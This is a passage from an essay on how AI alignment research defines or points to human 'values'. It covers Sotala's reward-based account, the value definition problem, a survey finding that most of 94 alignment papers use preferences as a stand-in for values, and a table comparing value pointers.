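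This is a strong reply for limited tasks. An AI that draws up the rota can rely on what the residents say, since its mistakes will be small and the residents can complain about them. The same pointer would be a poor guide for an AI deciding what human life should be like in a thousand years. Nobody could ask the people affected, and most of the options would be as strange as the headset.

### Saying what values are

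Sotala thinks that designers have to say what kind of thing a value is before they can build a machine that learns values. The usual substitute is preference, which economists treat as a black box that turns a situation into a choice. He argues that this leaves out too much. In one psychological test, a child points at a tray with two treats or a tray with five, knowing that they will get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five and so get two. A machine that learned only from choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

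Knowing people's preferences without the reasons for them also gives no guidance when the world changes. American law once held that landowners owned the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Sotala's explanation is that landowners lost little from the change and it made a new kind of travel possible. A machine that had learned only that landowners preferred to own the air could not have reasoned this way.

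Sotala defines a person's values as concepts that group together situations in which the person has been rewarded, and that have therefore acquired a positive or negative feeling. A machine could learn what a person finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to their concepts, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. The definition supplies a reference rule because it specifies what the machine should look for in a person, without listing any values or stating what makes a life good.

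Sotala's definition also shows how the rule chosen for identifying values can determine which values a machine acts on. Wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain, and people can strongly want something they don't enjoy. As a preliminary conjecture, Sotala bases his definition mainly on liking, because wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion. A machine built on this definition would take cigarettes away from a smoker who craves them without enjoying them, while one built on wanting would buy more. Sotala acknowledges that his account makes no new testable predictions yet and does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

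In 2019 another writer posed what he called the value definition problem: to have the best chance of a good outcome, what should designers try to get an AI to want? A good answer should make the AI easier to align, require no abilities the AI won't have, and be good for people if it succeeds. "Do what I mean" fails because all the difficulty remains in working out what people mean, and in extreme cases they may not mean anything definite.

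The essay orders answers from the most to the least direct definition of value: a utility function written by programmers, learning people's preferences under a fixed ethical theory, CEV, and "be nice". Bostrom favours the indirect end because he thinks a superintelligence will probably know better than its designers on most topics. The essay argues that a less direct definition requires more of the AI and gives engineers less guidance about what to build, so designers will have to do some of the philosophy themselves.

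### Leaving the word open

Others would leave "value" undefined for now. In one alignment research convention, the word is a placeholder for whatever the speaker thinks the future should contain, whether that is CEV, a familiar list such as truth, love and achievement, or simply not being turned into paperclips. Much of the engineering is the same in each case. Designers have to convey the goal to the AI, keep it stable when the AI modifies itself, and be able to recover from mistakes.

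The placeholder works for dividing up research, but it is not completely neutral. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed that the only proper goal is to get better at compressing sensory information. If he were right, conveying the goal would be much easier, and the complexity of human values would not matter. Someone who thinks that an AI's own desires should come first would reject trying to point an AI at human values at all.

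A reader of the essay on the value definition problem suggested leaving the question to future people. If everyone had an AI that tried to work out and satisfy its user's values, people might end poverty first and then decide together what they care about. The author replied that each AI would still need a fairly direct definition of its user's preferences. That is true, but it is less demanding than defining the good for humanity. For everyday help, reasonable definitions mostly lead to the same actions, and users can object when they don't. The plan still assumes that AIs serving everyone's immediate wishes would leave people free and able to have that discussion later.

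### What alignment papers do

In practice, most researchers leave "values" undefined and use preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They selected frequently cited papers that cited any of four influential ones and discussed value alignment more than in passing. At least two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. At first the list did not ask whether the paper defined values, because the researchers had assumed that it would.

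| What the 94 papers do | Share |
|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Base values on principles | 9% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use utility maximization, openly or implicitly | 87% |
| Name no specific group whose values the AI should follow | 91% |

These figures are approximate. The readers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. They would have agreed about 67% of the time if each had answered "no" to a random 79% of papers, since 0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67. They agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. The sample also favours preferences, because all four starting papers are about training AI systems with human feedback. A sample that started from work on CEV would look different.

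Preferences can be a poor guide to values. The IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, notes (2026) that developers of most widely used systems assume an AI that satisfies human preferences will also respect human values, although some kinds of preference reflect people's needs better than others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that the standard theory of rational choice gives no criteria for which preferences are acceptable, so a resident's preference for excluding newcomers from the card table would count as much as any other.

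There is "no need to solve human values" before aligning a superhuman research assistant well enough to avoid catastrophe, according to a 2023 paper quoted by Smart and colleagues. This position makes sense if the reasonable rules give the same answers about catastrophes and the assistant only does work that people can judge.

These systems have a target even without a definition. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022), one of the four starting papers, acknowledges that its method aligns GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the data labellers and the researchers. The hiring of labellers and the instructions they received were therefore part of the reference rule. Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people supplied ratings, which makes it hard for readers to tell whose preferences the rule picked out.

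### What each pointer leaves to its designers

None of the pointers below requires a list of values or necessary and sufficient conditions. They differ in what determines the target, which decisions remain, and whether anyone could notice a mistake.

| Pointer | What fixes the target | What designers still have to decide | What could reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept the AI has learned | The training data and the method used to locate the concept | Which of several neighbouring concepts to use, and what should happen when the AI's concepts change | Unusual cases in which neighbouring concepts disagree |
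| A value named in training | The model's concept of the value, the examples and the training method | Which examples to include, and which side effects to accept | Tests of behaviour that the training did not cover |
| The good as evaluators judge it | The evaluators' verdicts and the habits of the training method | Who evaluates, what they can see, and how to handle their predictable mistakes | Cases in which someone knows more than the evaluators |
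| What particular people want | Those people, and assumptions about how their wants lead to their actions | Whose wants count, at what time, and how to combine them | Objections from the people themselves, if the AI takes them seriously |
| What people would conclude after reflection | The AI's model of those people, and the method of idealization | Who takes part, what they learn and in what order, what counts as manipulation, and what to do if they disagree | Only the judgment of people who have not gone through the reflection |
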